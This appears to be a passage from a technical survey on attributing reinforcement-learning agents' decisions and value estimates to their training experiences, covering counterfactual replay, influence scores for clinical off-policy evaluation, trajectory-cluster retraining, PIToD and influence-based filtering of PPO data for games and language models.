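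The proof uses two environments and an agent with a single parameter. The first experience sets the parameter to 0, and without that experience it would have been −1. The environment then produces a 0 or a 1, which the agent copies as its final parameter. When the parameter is 0, both environments produce a 1 half the time. When it is −1, the probability of a 1 is 1.8% in the first environment and 98.2% in the second.

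The logs look the same in both environments, and replay gives an effect of zero in each because the agent copies the recorded number whatever came before. But the experience raised the expected final parameter by 0.48 in the first environment and lowered it by 0.48 in the second. Replay misses this because the original agent's logs don't record how the environment would have responded to a different agent.

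Logs can be sufficient if the agent affects its later data *only through its actions*. The next state and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the agent did, but not directly on its parameters. A corridor meets this condition, since a wet floor responds to where the robot drives and not to the weights in its network. The environment's own probabilities are then the same for both agents, and they cancel when we compare how likely each agent is to produce a given history. What remains is a product over the later steps:

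P_w(c) / P(c) = Π ( changed policy's probability of the action / original policy's probability of the action ).

We replay each history with the changed agent, multiply the result by this ratio and take the average. In the bandit, the ratio is 0.0051 / 0.0050 = 1.02 for a good pull and 0.9949 / 0.9950 = 0.9999 for a bad one. The weighted average is 0.005 × 1.02 × 0.6477 + 0.995 × 0.9999 × 0.0051 = 0.008377, which matches the result of collecting the data again.

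This requires a known update rule, known action probabilities and a target we can compute from the logged data. The original agent must also have had some chance of producing every history the changed agent could produce.

Reweighting works well when there are few random choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* tested it on 22 million result pages from the search engine Bing, where a random multiplier changed the threshold that an advert had to meet to appear prominently. The reweighted data accurately predicted what happened on a separate set of pages where the threshold was about 18% lower. But training an agent involves a long series of choices, and their ratios multiply. If the changed agent is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the history gets a weight of about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003. A few histories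 then dominate the average. One remedy is to discard histories with extreme weights and bound the error this causes.

Another, more basic obstacle is that the theorem assumes we know how likely each history is, while an engineer usually has the log of one training run, which is a single history. With a fast simulator, removing the experience and retraining many times is simpler.

The action-only condition can also fail in ordinary training setups. Irfan and colleagues moved their car to the next stage only once its current policy had reached the goal from at least 16 of 20 starts, so the roads it saw next depended directly on what it had learned. The calculation may be able to include a written rule like this. But if a human trainer changes the tasks by intuition, the logs alone aren't enough to determine what a different agent would have seen.

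### When replay is close enough

Replay and recollection give closer values when the learning rate is smaller. If we cut the learning rate in the first bandit example from 0.03 to 0.003, a good pull adds 0.6 to the log-odds instead of 6. Expected replay is then +0.999 and recollection is +1.003.

There is a general guarantee for bandits of this kind, in which rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of each arm always stays above some number c, and no learning rate exceeds c / (1 − c). Let η be the learning rate when the experience occurs, n the number of later rounds and K the steepest slope of the target as a function of the final probability. The gap between expected replay and recollection is at most

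K · n / (16c³) · η · (the sum of the later learning rates).

Halving every learning rate cuts this limit to a quarter, while the direct effect of the experience falls by about half. Replay therefore becomes more accurate relative to the effect it measures. The first bandit example does not meet the condition, because c can be at most 0.005 there and the learning rate of 0.03 is about six times too high.

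The guarantee is weak for realistic runs. With c = 0.1, ten later rounds and a constant learning rate of 0.001, it allows a gap of up to 0.00625 in the final probability, even though the replay effect itself can't exceed 0.0025. At a constant rate, the allowed gap also grows with the square of the number of rounds. The real gap may be far smaller, but the guarantee can't be used to show that. It also doesn't cover neural networks.

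A compromise is to allow recollection for a limited time. The changed agent affects which data are collected for the next L rounds. After that, the data follow the original agent's behaviour, but the changed agent keeps learning from them until training ends. Setting L to 0 gives expected replay, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection. Each round of recollection adds its own part of the correction, so the error from stopping early is exactly the sum of the parts left out.

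The size of each part depends on how much of the original change survives in the agent's parameters, how strongly those parameters affect the data, and how much the final result depends on which data arrive. If any of these is zero, the round adds nothing. If the surviving change halves each round and the limits on the other two factors stay constant, seven rounds are enough to bring the limit on the error below 1% of its value for plain replay. If the change shrinks by only 10% per round, it takes 44 rounds. If it doesn't shrink at all, this argument doesn't justify relying on a short window.

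These quantities are hard to measure for a large network, so the case for a short window is mostly experimental. Liu and colleagues retrained agents on two simulated robot tasks over two consecutive rounds, collecting new rollouts from the changed policy. Accounting for the shift in later data barely improved their predictions, though they caution that this "need not hold universally".

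## Tracing a decision through fixed data

If an agent learns only from a fixed set of records, removing one record doesn't change the others, so replaying the remaining records and collecting the data again give the same answer. Researchers train agents this way on hospital records, archived gameplay and logs from older robots. The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to retrain the agent once for each record.

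### Records that sway a value estimate

A hospital needs to know how patients would do under a treatment policy before adopting it. Trying the policy on patients is risky, so *off-policy evaluation* estimates its value from the records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. The estimate may depend heavily on a few odd *transitions*, which are recorded steps that each consist of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma et al., 2020) looks for these transitions so that a clinician can check them.

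Their main method estimates the value of an action by averaging over similar recorded cases, or neighbours. Each neighbour j contributes

y_j = r_j + γ · q′_j,

where r_j is its reward and q′_j is the estimated value of its next state if the policy under evaluation chooses the next action. If an estimate q is the average of N neighbours, the direct influence of neighbour j on it is

(y_j − q) / (N − 1).

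Suppose five neighbours average −0.3 and one of them contributes −0.9. Without that one, the average would be −0.15, so it lowered the estimate by 0.15. With 51 neighbours and the same average, it would lower the estimate by only 0.012. (Gottesman and colleagues subtract the other way round, but they flag transitions by the size of the influence, so the sign makes no difference.)

A transition also influences the estimates indirectly, because changing one state's value changes the values of the states that lead to it. The method multiplies each change by the discount factor and by its weight in the earlier state's estimate, then adds up the results. It averages these totals over the patients' starting states to get the transition's influence on the policy's overall value, and flags the transition if that influence is more than 5% of the estimated value. Computing the influence of every transition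 takes less time than the evaluation itself.

Gottesman and colleagues first tried this on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could compare each estimate with the true value. In one case the estimate was off by less than 1%, and the method flagged nothing. In another, with too few records, the error was 38%, and the method flagged a chain of transitions that ended in a state where no similar patient had received the treatment the policy would choose next. An analyst can reject such an estimate without asking a doctor. In the last two cases, the method flagged transitions from typical patients when the error was 8% and from extreme outliers when it was 23%. A doctor would have to spot that difference. These four chosen cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it gives the right warning.

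The test on real data used records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded cases, and the reward depended on the patient's next blood pressure. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions from 346 patients. For each one, an intensive-care doctor saw the patient's treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness, along with the readings just before and after.

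One transition, in which a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, accounted for 29% of the estimate. Nobody had given any treatment, and the other readings were normal. The doctor judged the low reading to be either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly but received fluids only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. The researchers replaced the low blood pressure reading with the patient's last normal value and moved the fluids one step earlier, and the method no longer flagged either transition. The doctor's explanations are plausible, but the records can't confirm them. The estimate stopped depending on these two readings, but that doesn't prove it became more accurate.

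This kind of attribution explains an estimate, not a learned policy. The researchers had derived the treatment policy from a separate set of 346 patients, so the faulty blood pressure reading could affect only how good the policy appeared, not what it recommends. Influence also depends on the estimator. On one set of simulated cancer data, the five most influential trajectories were different for each of three other estimators.

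### Retraining without a group of trajectories

Explaining the policy itself requires removing data from the training that produced it. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this with groups of trajectories. *TREX* (2026), a later work on agents with several objectives, gives the usual reason for choosing trajectories over single data points: an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. The method has five steps:

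1. *Encode.* A neural network trained on sequences reads each trajectory's states, actions and rewards. Averaging its outputs turns the trajectory into one list of numbers.
2. *Cluster.* An algorithm called X-means groups trajectories with similar lists and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. *Retrain.* For each cluster, the researchers train a new agent on all the data except that cluster, keeping the algorithm, settings and starting parameters the same.
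4. *Compare actions.* In the state to be explained, they find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's.
5. *Attribute.* If several agents tie, they choose the one whose training data changed least and attribute the action to the cluster it didn't see. To measure the change, they add up the lists for all the trajectories in each dataset, normalise the sums and compare them.

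The last step is meant to find the smallest change in the data that would have changed the decision. Clustering makes this search practical by reducing the number of training runs. The simplest test environment, a grid world, had 60 trajectories in 10 clusters, so the method needed 11 runs instead of 61.

In the grid world, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. At one cell it chose to go right, and the method attributed this choice to a cluster of trajectories and displayed three of them. One passed through the cell, and the other two were some distance away. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experiences can strongly influence a decision. However, they retrained the agent without the whole cluster and then picked the trajectories to display by how well they matched the current situation. The test does not show what would happen if only one of the distant trajectories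 were missing.

The other environments were Seaquest, a submarine game; HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner; and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The researchers first cut the Seaquest trajectories into 30-step pieces and the HalfCheetah trajectories into 25-step pieces.

| Environment | Clusters | Original agent's value estimate | Removals that raised the estimate | Clusters with the most decisions |
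|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 10 | 0.306 | 0 | Cluster 6 (50%), cluster 3, crossing the middle to a goal (38%) |
| Seaquest | 8 | 86.0 | 2 | Cluster 5, submarine destroyed (31%), cluster 7, fighting at the surface (26%) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 131.5 | 3 | Cluster 7 (20%), cluster 9, long forward strides (16%) |
| Breakout | 11 | 1.46 | 2 | Cluster 3, losing a life (31%), cluster 2, shots from the right corner (26%) |

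Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's estimate matches or exceeds those of all the retrained agents in the first three environments, but their figures show exceptions for two clusters in Seaquest and three in HalfCheetah. The estimates are forwards-looking predictions, not scores from actual play, so removing data can raise them by making an agent too optimistic. For example, an agent trained without any data in which its submarine is destroyed might well predict a higher score.

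The attributions also don't match the effects of removal. Leaving out Seaquest's cluster 3 cut the value estimate from 86 to 3 and changed the chosen action in 94% of states, more than any other removal. Yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to that cluster. In Breakout, it attributed no decisions to the two clusters whose removal lowered the estimate most. The likely cause is the method's preference for small changes in the data. Breakout's four most-attributed clusters are the four whose removal changed the data summary least, and Seaquest's top three fit the same pattern. A cluster's large share of decisions may therefore reflect how little it stands out in the summary as much as how strongly it shaped the agent.

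Retraining noise is another problem. In Seaquest, every retrained agent disagreed with the original in about 90–94% of states, whichever cluster was removed. The game has 18 possible actions, so two agents choosing at random would disagree about 94% of the time. Every cluster could be essential, or any change to the training data could greatly change the agent's choices. Telling these apart would require retraining on all the data with a different random seed, or removing random trajectories, and the paper's tables include neither control. The grid-world results are more convincing because each removal changed the action in only 2–14% of states.

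Deshmukh and colleagues also argue that the actions that differed most were usually ones the original agent considered poor. This holds well in HalfCheetah, where the difference in action and the difference in value have a correlation of 0.99 across clusters in their figures. In Seaquest the correlation is about 0.45, and it turns negative without cluster 3.

They repeated the Seaquest analysis with another learning algorithm and found that the same clusters received the most decisions, which they take as a sign of reliability. But the table for the second algorithm lists the same disagreement rates as the first, to four decimal places, for all eight clusters. Two separately trained sets of agents would almost never produce that, so one column is probably a copying error. Some agreement would be expected anyway, because the attribution rule uses data summaries that are the same for both algorithms.

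### Asking people to pick the trajectories

Deshmukh and colleagues then tested whether people would pick the same trajectories as the method. Ten participants who understood the grid world saw an action and several trajectories. The method had attributed the action to some of these, and of the others, one was random and one came from a different cluster. When asked which trajectory best explained the action, participants chose an attributed one 70% of the time. A chart of the study's second task suggests that half of the options were attributed trajectories, in which case guessing would give 50%.

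In the second task, participants marked every trajectory they considered relevant. On average, nine of the ten participants marked one of the attributed trajectories, but they marked another attributed trajectory about as often as a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the mismatches as people failing to identify the real causes of the decision. This assumes that the attributions were correct, which the study didn't test, so participants who rejected an attributed trajectory might have been right.

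### What others could reproduce

The original code covered only the grid world. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study that borrows the original title, therefore rebuilt the other environments from scratch. They tested four claims:

| Claim | Result | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | Partly confirmed | New experiments and visualisations |
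| Trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable behaviour | Partly confirmed | Other encoders and clustering algorithms |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Partly confirmed | A numerical measure in place of selected examples |
| People correctly identify the attributed trajectories | Not confirmed | Nothing: they judged the original experiments too limited to support it |

The first result fits the original tables, where some removals raised the estimate. The second affects the rest of the method because each retrained agent is defined by the cluster it didn't see, so a different clustering would give a different set of possible explanations for the same action.

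A second team, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), reached a more favourable verdict in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They rebuilt Seaquest and HalfCheetah, tried another way of clustering, ranked the trajectories within each cluster, and concluded that the method was effective. However, their larger human study suggested that people found the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. Explanations would be most useful in those environments, since people can already work out most of what happens in a small grid.

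### Attributing to a stretch of behaviour

A long trajectory can contain several behaviours. For example, a submarine may dive, fight and then surface for oxygen, so attributing an action to the whole trajectory does little to identify the relevant part. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) splits trajectories into behaviours and then attributes each action to one of them.

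Their encoder reads the states and actions so far and assigns each moment one code from a fixed list, while a second network learns to predict the next states from these codes. Many codes can describe slightly different versions of the same behaviour, so the researchers link the codes in a graph, based on how often one follows another and how similar they are, and then cut the graph into clusters. In Seaquest, the clusters included moving left, moving right and filling up with oxygen. In a grid world with lava and two goals, they included crossing the lava and getting stuck at a wall.

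For each behaviour, the researchers train a model to imitate the actions in its segments. To explain an agent's action in a given state, they run every imitation model on that state and attribute the action to the behaviour whose model outputs the most similar action.

This measures resemblance, because nothing is removed from the agent's training. Suppose a delivery robot turns right at a junction, and its data contain two behaviours that also turn right there, "go to the charger" and "avoid the wet patch". The method picks the behaviour whose model matches more closely, even if the robot would have turned right without seeing that behaviour. This usefully labels what the agent seems to be doing, but showing where it learned to do so would take a further experiment, such as retraining it without the segments.

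Rishav and colleagues report high accuracy but give no accuracy figures, and their evidence consists mainly of examples. They also tuned the graph to produce clusters that people could interpret, which partly explains why many clusters look meaningful. Even so, several clusters in the grid world and in Seaquest are only varieties of exploration. The printed formula for the graph also adds the distance between two codes to the strength of their link. This would pull dissimilar codes together, the opposite of the stated aim, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the formula against the published code.

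### Removing experiences without retraining

Many agents store past experiences in a *replay buffer* and draw random batches from it throughout training. In 2018, Giang Dao, Indrajeet Mishra and Minwoo Lee made an early attempt to find the influential moments in such training. Their *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* recorded influential states as the agent learned, using a sparse kernel model, which makes predictions by comparing a new state with a small number of stored ones. The stored states show what the model relies on, but not what the agent would have done without them.

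Retraining the agent without each experience in turn would take a great deal of computation, because a buffer can hold a million experiences. Hiraoka and colleagues avoid this with a method called Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD), which leaves part of the agent's networks untrained on each experience.

The policy and the critic each consist of 20 small networks whose outputs are combined. Each group of experiences gets a random *mask*, which selects about half of the networks to learn from that group. The *flipped mask* selects the others. To estimate how the agent would perform without the group, the researchers switch to the networks selected by the flipped mask and measure the change in performance. They use groups of 5,000 consecutive experiences because the influence of a single one was negligible.

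With four networks, A to D, the experiences from one week might train only A and B. Running the agent on C and D then estimates its performance without that week. If the next week's experiences train only B and C, running the agent on A and D gives the estimate for that week. One training run therefore covers every group. On Humanoid, the largest simulated robot tested, this took about 140,000 seconds, or 1.6 days. Retraining separately without each group would take an estimated 462 days.

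The networks are not completely separate. When B and C learn from the second week, the critic's training target comes from both of them, and B has already learned from the first week. Some of the first week's influence can therefore reach C, which is supposed to be free of it. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the flipped networks are unaffected, but their proof assumes that the networks in a group's mask are influenced almost entirely by that group. That assumption is hard to accept when each network learns from about half of all the groups.

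The flipped mask also removes more than one group's influence. Two random masks agree on half of the networks on average, so switching off the networks trained on one group also switches off about half of those trained on any other. If two groups had the same mask, the method couldn't distinguish their effects.

The data in the buffer come from an agent that is still learning. The agent collects them with all of its networks, including those that learned from the group in question. PIToD keeps these data fixed when it estimates the group's influence, so the estimate doesn't account for the different data the agent might have collected without the group.

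### Checking the masks

Hiraoka and colleagues tested PIToD on four simulated robots by checking how often networks that had learned from an experience did better on it than networks that hadn't, where guessing would give 50%. Critic networks did better if they predicted the experience's training target more accurately, and those that had learned from the experience did so more than 90% of the time on every robot. Policy networks did better if they chose actions that the critic rated more highly in the same state. Those that had learned from the experience did so more than 70% of the time on Hopper, a one-legged robot, more than 80% on two others and more than 90% on Humanoid.

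These figures show that the masks separate the networks to some extent, but the test is lenient. It checks only the direction of an experience's effect on its own prediction, not the size of its effect on the agent's performance. The researchers estimated how long retraining would take but didn't do it, so they had no leave-one-out effects to compare their results with.

They also used the method to improve poorly performing agents. They ran ten training runs on each robot, took the two worst and switched off the group of experiences with the most harmful estimated influence. On Hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences showed the robot stumbling or falling. On Humanoid, the same procedure cut the error in the critic's value estimates from about 30 to 20 on the researchers' scale.

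The improvement is large, but it may not all come from removing bad experiences. A Hopper run ends with about 125 groups, so the researchers measured the returns of about 125 half-sized agents and chose the best. Some would do better than the full agent by chance, especially when the full agent was one of the worst in ten. A fair control would be to pick the best of 125 random halves chosen without regard to the groups. Measuring the returns also took as many as 3 million extra steps in the simulator.

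In a test on eight other tasks, the researchers planted 5,000 experiences halfway through training with rewards reversed and multiplied by 100. On seven of the eight, PIToD correctly showed that these experiences had an unusually strong influence on the critic's prediction errors. But its estimates also showed that they *reduced* the error in the critic's estimates of long-run return, so a designer looking only for experiences that increased this error would have kept them. Some later experiences did increase it, and Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the false rewards interfered with learning from the other data.

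PIToD has to be built into the agent before training starts, and splitting the agent into masked halves can make it learn less well. PIToD's scores describe the masked agent, and an ordinary agent trained on the same task might depend on different experiences.

### Cost, grouping and hidden influence

The four methods remove different things, or nothing, so their costs aren't prices for the same answer.

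| Method | Unit | What it explains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | One transition | The estimated value of a fixed policy | Less than the evaluation itself |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of trajectories | An action | One training run per cluster |
| Rishav and colleagues | A cluster of short segments | An action, by resemblance | One encoder, plus one imitation model per behaviour |
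| Hiraoka and colleagues | 5,000 consecutive experiences | Prediction errors or the agent's return | One modified training run, plus tests of each half-agent |

The experiences identified as the cause of a decision can depend on how the analyst groups the data. Suppose that 20 of the delivery robot's hundred slips would have been enough to teach it to take the long way round. If all the slips are in one cluster, removing that cluster changes the robot's choice. If they are split into two clusters of 50, removing either one changes nothing, so the method identifies neither as the cause. It may then attribute the choice to an unrelated cluster whose removal happened to alter the agent. Larger clusters avoid this problem but mix the slips with other events, so the user can't tell which events taught the robot to avoid the patch.

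Hiraoka and colleagues group experiences by time, so mistakes spread throughout training would end up in many groups, each with little influence. In the method of Gottesman and colleagues, duplicates hide influence more directly, because each additional neighbour dilutes the influence of the others. A faulty blood pressure reading copied into 50 similar records could distort the estimate without any single copy reaching the 5% threshold. Looking for near copies and removing them together would catch this. An analyst can remove clusters two at a time, but ten clusters make 45 pairs, and each pair needs another training run.

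Resemblance doesn't have this problem, since a behaviour that appears a thousand times is as easy to match as one that appears ten times. But resemblance can't show that either behaviour was necessary.

Any method that retrains the agent needs more runs because training is noisy. Keeping the starting parameters the same doesn't remove the noise, because leaving out data changes the batches the agent learns from, and small early differences can grow. Training the original agent and ten retrained ones with five seeds each takes 55 runs. Removing an equally large random set of trajectories for each cluster, again with five seeds, adds 50 more. A decision should be attributed to a cluster only if removing that cluster changes the agent's action more reliably than removing the random set does.

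## Scoring the experiences of one training round

The data stay fixed within a single round of PPO, so Hu and colleagues treat each round as a small offline problem and estimate how much each record in the buffer contributed to that round's change in the policy. A record also affects the data the agent collects later, but they see no easy way to trace this effect because sampling an action is random and not differentiable. They warn that if scores computed over many rounds leave out this effect, their errors could compound.

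### Two targets and one score

The first target function is the log-probability of an action in a given state, log π(a | s). It suits questions about a single choice, such as why a car slowed down.

The second target is about how well the agent performs. Expected return is the obvious choice, but it has two problems. A classifier has a fixed test set, while the states an agent meets depend on its policy. Returns from single runs also vary so much that the scores would be very noisy. Hu and colleagues use a stand-in:

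f_return = average of [ log π(a | s) · Â(s, a) ],

where Â is the advantage estimate and the average runs over states and actions from a reference policy. The target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The reference policy is the one that started the round, so the buffer already holds all the data this needs.

The score of record i is TracIn applied to one round:

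I_i = Σ ∇f · ∇L(z_i),

summed over the updates in the round that used the record. L is PPO's objective, which training maximises, so a positive score means that the record raised the target. In the game and robot experiments, a buffer held 2,048 records and PPO went over it ten times, so each sum has ten terms.

At the start of a round, the return score has a simple meaning. The probability ratio is 1 for every record and clipping has no effect, so a record's gradient g_i is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient of f_return is the average of these same gradients over the buffer. If ḡ is that average, then

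I_i = ḡ · g_i.

A record therefore gets a positive score if it pushes the policy in the same direction as the whole buffer. In the delivery robot example, the robot is equally likely to take either branch at the fork, and the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the long branch. Buffer A holds one clean crossing of the wet patch, one slip and two trips down the long branch. Buffer B holds two clean crossings, one slip and one long trip.

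| Experience | Advantage | Push towards the long branch | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short branch, no slip | +1.855 | −0.93 | −0.067 | +0.165 |
| Short branch, slip | −2.145 | +1.07 | +0.078 | −0.190 |
| Long branch | +0.145 | +0.07 | +0.005 | −0.013 |

The average push in buffer A is +0.07, towards the better branch. Removing the one record with a negative score raises it to +0.41. In buffer B, where the robot was lucky, the average push is −0.18, towards the worse branch. Removing the records with negative scores, the slip and the long trip, strengthens that push to −0.93. Luck matters less in a buffer of thousands of records, but a critic that is wrong about a whole class of states would distort the scores in the same way.

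### What the most harmful records had in common

Hu and colleagues looked at the records with the most negative return scores. In FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, these records included moves away from the goal with positive advantage estimates and moves towards it with negative ones, in rounds 2, 5 and 10. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only the area in front of it, the agent was drifting away from the goal in some of the lowest-scoring records, yet the advantage estimate was positive.

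For FrozenLake, they compared each advantage estimate with an advantage measured by averaging many returns. Many of the most harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign and large errors. The product of the estimated and measured advantages, which is positive when their signs agree, tended to fall from the most helpful records to the most harmful.

This follows from the formula for the score, because a record with the wrong sign pushes against other records of the same move and so scores badly as long as most of those are right. However, the measured advantages seem to come from repeated visits within the same buffer. If so, the score and the check both compare a record with the rest of its buffer, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

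Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, which discards records whose estimated and measured advantages have opposite signs, starting with the largest errors. This filter should work as well as their own method if wrong advantages are the whole problem. It did in FrozenLake, but in MiniGrid it did worse than ordinary PPO. The agent may have visited each MiniGrid state too rarely to give good measurements, or the gradients may carry information that the advantages lack. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

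### Three phases in learning to slow down

The action target gave a different kind of result. In Highway, a driving task, Hu and colleagues followed one behaviour, slowing down when close behind another vehicle, and looked at the records that raised its probability most in each round. These records passed through three phases:

1. *Simple association.* The top records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, whatever the traffic looked like.
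2. *Clustering.* The top records still showed this pairing, but now came from states similar to the target state, with a vehicle close ahead.
3. *Noise.* Most scores were close to zero, and the top records no longer had much in common beyond the original pairing.

To measure the clustering, they computed a *roughness* for each round:

roughness = Σ w_ij · (I_i − I_j)² / Σ w_ij.

The sums run over pairs of similar records with positive scores. Here w_ij is the similarity of the two states, and the scores are scaled so that the largest is 1. Suppose two records show a car close ahead and have a similarity of 0.9, while a third shows an open road and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. If their scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, in that order, the roughness is 0.14. Swapping the second and third scores raises it to 0.72. In Highway, roughness was high at first, dropped sharply in the second phase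 and stayed low. The same happened in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

A likely explanation is that an untrained network responds to most states in much the same way, so training it on an open-road experience also changes its behavior in traffic. Later in training, it responds to the two differently. But the similarities were calculated using the network from the end of training, so they would miss any other feature by which the early network may have grouped states.

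The third phase is also partly due to the choice of target. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. With two actions, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is one minus the probability, which falls from 0.5 at even odds to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Scores near zero therefore mean that the behaviour has little room left to grow, though it may still depend on the data.

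### Filtering the buffer

Hu and colleagues then removed the records with negative return scores and repeated the round's updates from the same starting policy. They tested many rounds separately this way, with three random seeds. Returns mostly rose, while removing a similar number of random records mostly lowered them. The filter failed in round 9 of Highway, where ordinary PPO was also getting worse. As in buffer B, agreement with the average update is a poor guide to which records to keep when that update is bad.

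*Iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF) turns this into a training algorithm:

1. Collect a buffer with the current policy.
2. Score every record against the return target, using only the parameters at the start of the round.
3. Discard a chosen share of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. Run PPO's usual updates on the rest.
5. Collect the next buffer with the new policy.

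The shortcut in step 2 avoids a full training pass, and another trick computes the inner products without storing a gradient for each record. Scoring took 0.1 to 0.25 seconds per round, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for PPO's ordinary updates.

Across six environments, IIF needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match standard training, and the paper reports run-time savings of 29–72%. IIF also reached a higher final return in almost every environment. Discarding random records did worse than not filtering, so the benefit doesn't come from using less data. The results are averages over three seeds. The share of discarded records was tuned for each environment, which probably makes IIF look somewhat better than it would on a new task.

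Liu and colleagues, a team that includes four of the original authors, tested IIF again on six tasks with a version of PPO that uses a penalty instead of clipping. IIF needed 14–47% less data than standard training to reach the same returns, but it took longer to run on two of the tasks, by about 10% on the four-legged robot Ant and 33% on FrozenLake.

### Why some harmful records should stay

Discarding every record with a negative score is often too much. The table gives the average reduction in training rounds for different shares of the negative records:

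| Share discarded | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

In LunarLander, discarding all of them lost most of the benefit. In MiniGrid, the agent learned fastest on this measure when all of them were removed, but Hu and colleagues report that full removal generally made training less stable and lowered the final return.

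They attribute this to *non-additivity*, meaning that the effect of removing several experiences is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a robot's best speed is 1 metre per second and a round starts with it standing still. Three experiences change its speed by +1.4, −0.4 and −0.4, so it ends the round at 0.6. Removing either negative experience brings it to 1.0, the best speed. Removing both brings it to 1.4, which is as far from the best speed as 0.6, so each negative experience is harmful only when the other is present.

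Filtering also makes the average update larger, because the updates from the remaining records point in more similar directions. In buffer A, removing one record made the average update more than five times as large. A learning rate that suits the full buffer may therefore be too high for the filtered one.

### From game steps to whole responses

For language models, Hu and colleagues score whole responses. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write less toxic text. In each round, the model continued 256 prompts for 30 tokens each, and a toxicity classifier supplied a reward at the end of each response. A second reward at every token penalised drift from the original model.

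This mixture of rewards required a new target. With f_return, the filtered model improved faster at first but levelled off where standard PPO did. The researchers then weighted the log-probability of the whole response by the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's reward arrives. With this target, the model became less toxic than under standard PPO, including on different prompts with a different classifier.

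IIF discarded about half of the responses in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It matched standard PPO's result in 33% of the rounds and 17% of the run time. It reached its own, better result in 49% of the rounds and 25% of the run time, and this last figure is the roughly fourfold saving that Hu and colleagues report.

### Comparing responses with human solutions

IIF judges a response by the other responses in the buffer. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use an outside standard instead. Their method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), starts from a validation set of questions with step-by-step solutions that people prefer. It computes the gradient of the model's average error in predicting these solutions, ḡ_val, and scores each generated response by

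score(z_i) = ∇L_PPO(z_i) · ḡ_val.

Here L_PPO is a loss, which training minimises. A positive score therefore means that learning from the response should also make the human solutions more likely. I-PPO discards the responses with negative scores and weights the others by

w_i = score(z_i) / average score of the responses it keeps.

If four responses score 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, it drops the last one and gives the others weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

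Shu and colleagues chose PPO because GRPO's group-based advantages make it hard to score one response separately. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and questions about everyday behaviour. The table shows the percentage of all sampled answers that were correct, with standard errors:

| Model | Test | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.26 ± 0.85 | 46.10 ± 0.73 |
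| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 55.69 ± 0.45 | 68.26 ± 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench (physics) | 14.84 ± 0.48 | 22.11 ± 0.43 |
| Phi-3-4B | ECQA (everyday behaviour) | 70.98 ± 1.27 | 76.78 ± 1.25 |

I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons, but when Phi-3 answered each ECQA question by majority vote over its samples, it scored 74.34 ± 0.71 with I-PPO and 74.43 ± 0.35 with PPO. The standard errors come from running each trained model five times, so they seem to reflect variation in its answers and not in its training. Scores from a second training run could differ by more than these errors suggest.

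Random filtering and I-PPO without the weights both did worse than full I-PPO. But I-PPO also uses the human solutions to guide every update, while PPO has no access to them. None of the comparison methods trained directly on those solutions alongside PPO, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from identifying bad responses.

Shu and colleagues also examined whether the scores identify correct answers reached through bad reasoning. They used GPT-4o to label the responses, and 93 of the 100 labels they checked by hand matched. In mathematics, 27.3% of Llama-3's correct answers with negative scores skipped important steps, compared with 11.4% of those with positive scores. For Rho-1B, the figures were 30.4% and 18.8%. Rho-1B's correct answers with negative scores were also more likely to contain broken logic, at 9.1% compared with 3.6%.

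The scores carry some information about the text of the reasoning, but they are a poor detector of flaws. GPT-4o recognised no flaws in about 70% of Llama-3's correct answers with negative scores. Style may also explain much of the difference. One "shortcut" works out that a shop with 14 cats and a 2:3 ratio of cats to dogs has 21 dogs, which is sound but brief reasoning. The human solutions spell out their steps, so a score based on them would favour longer working even when shorter working is just as good.

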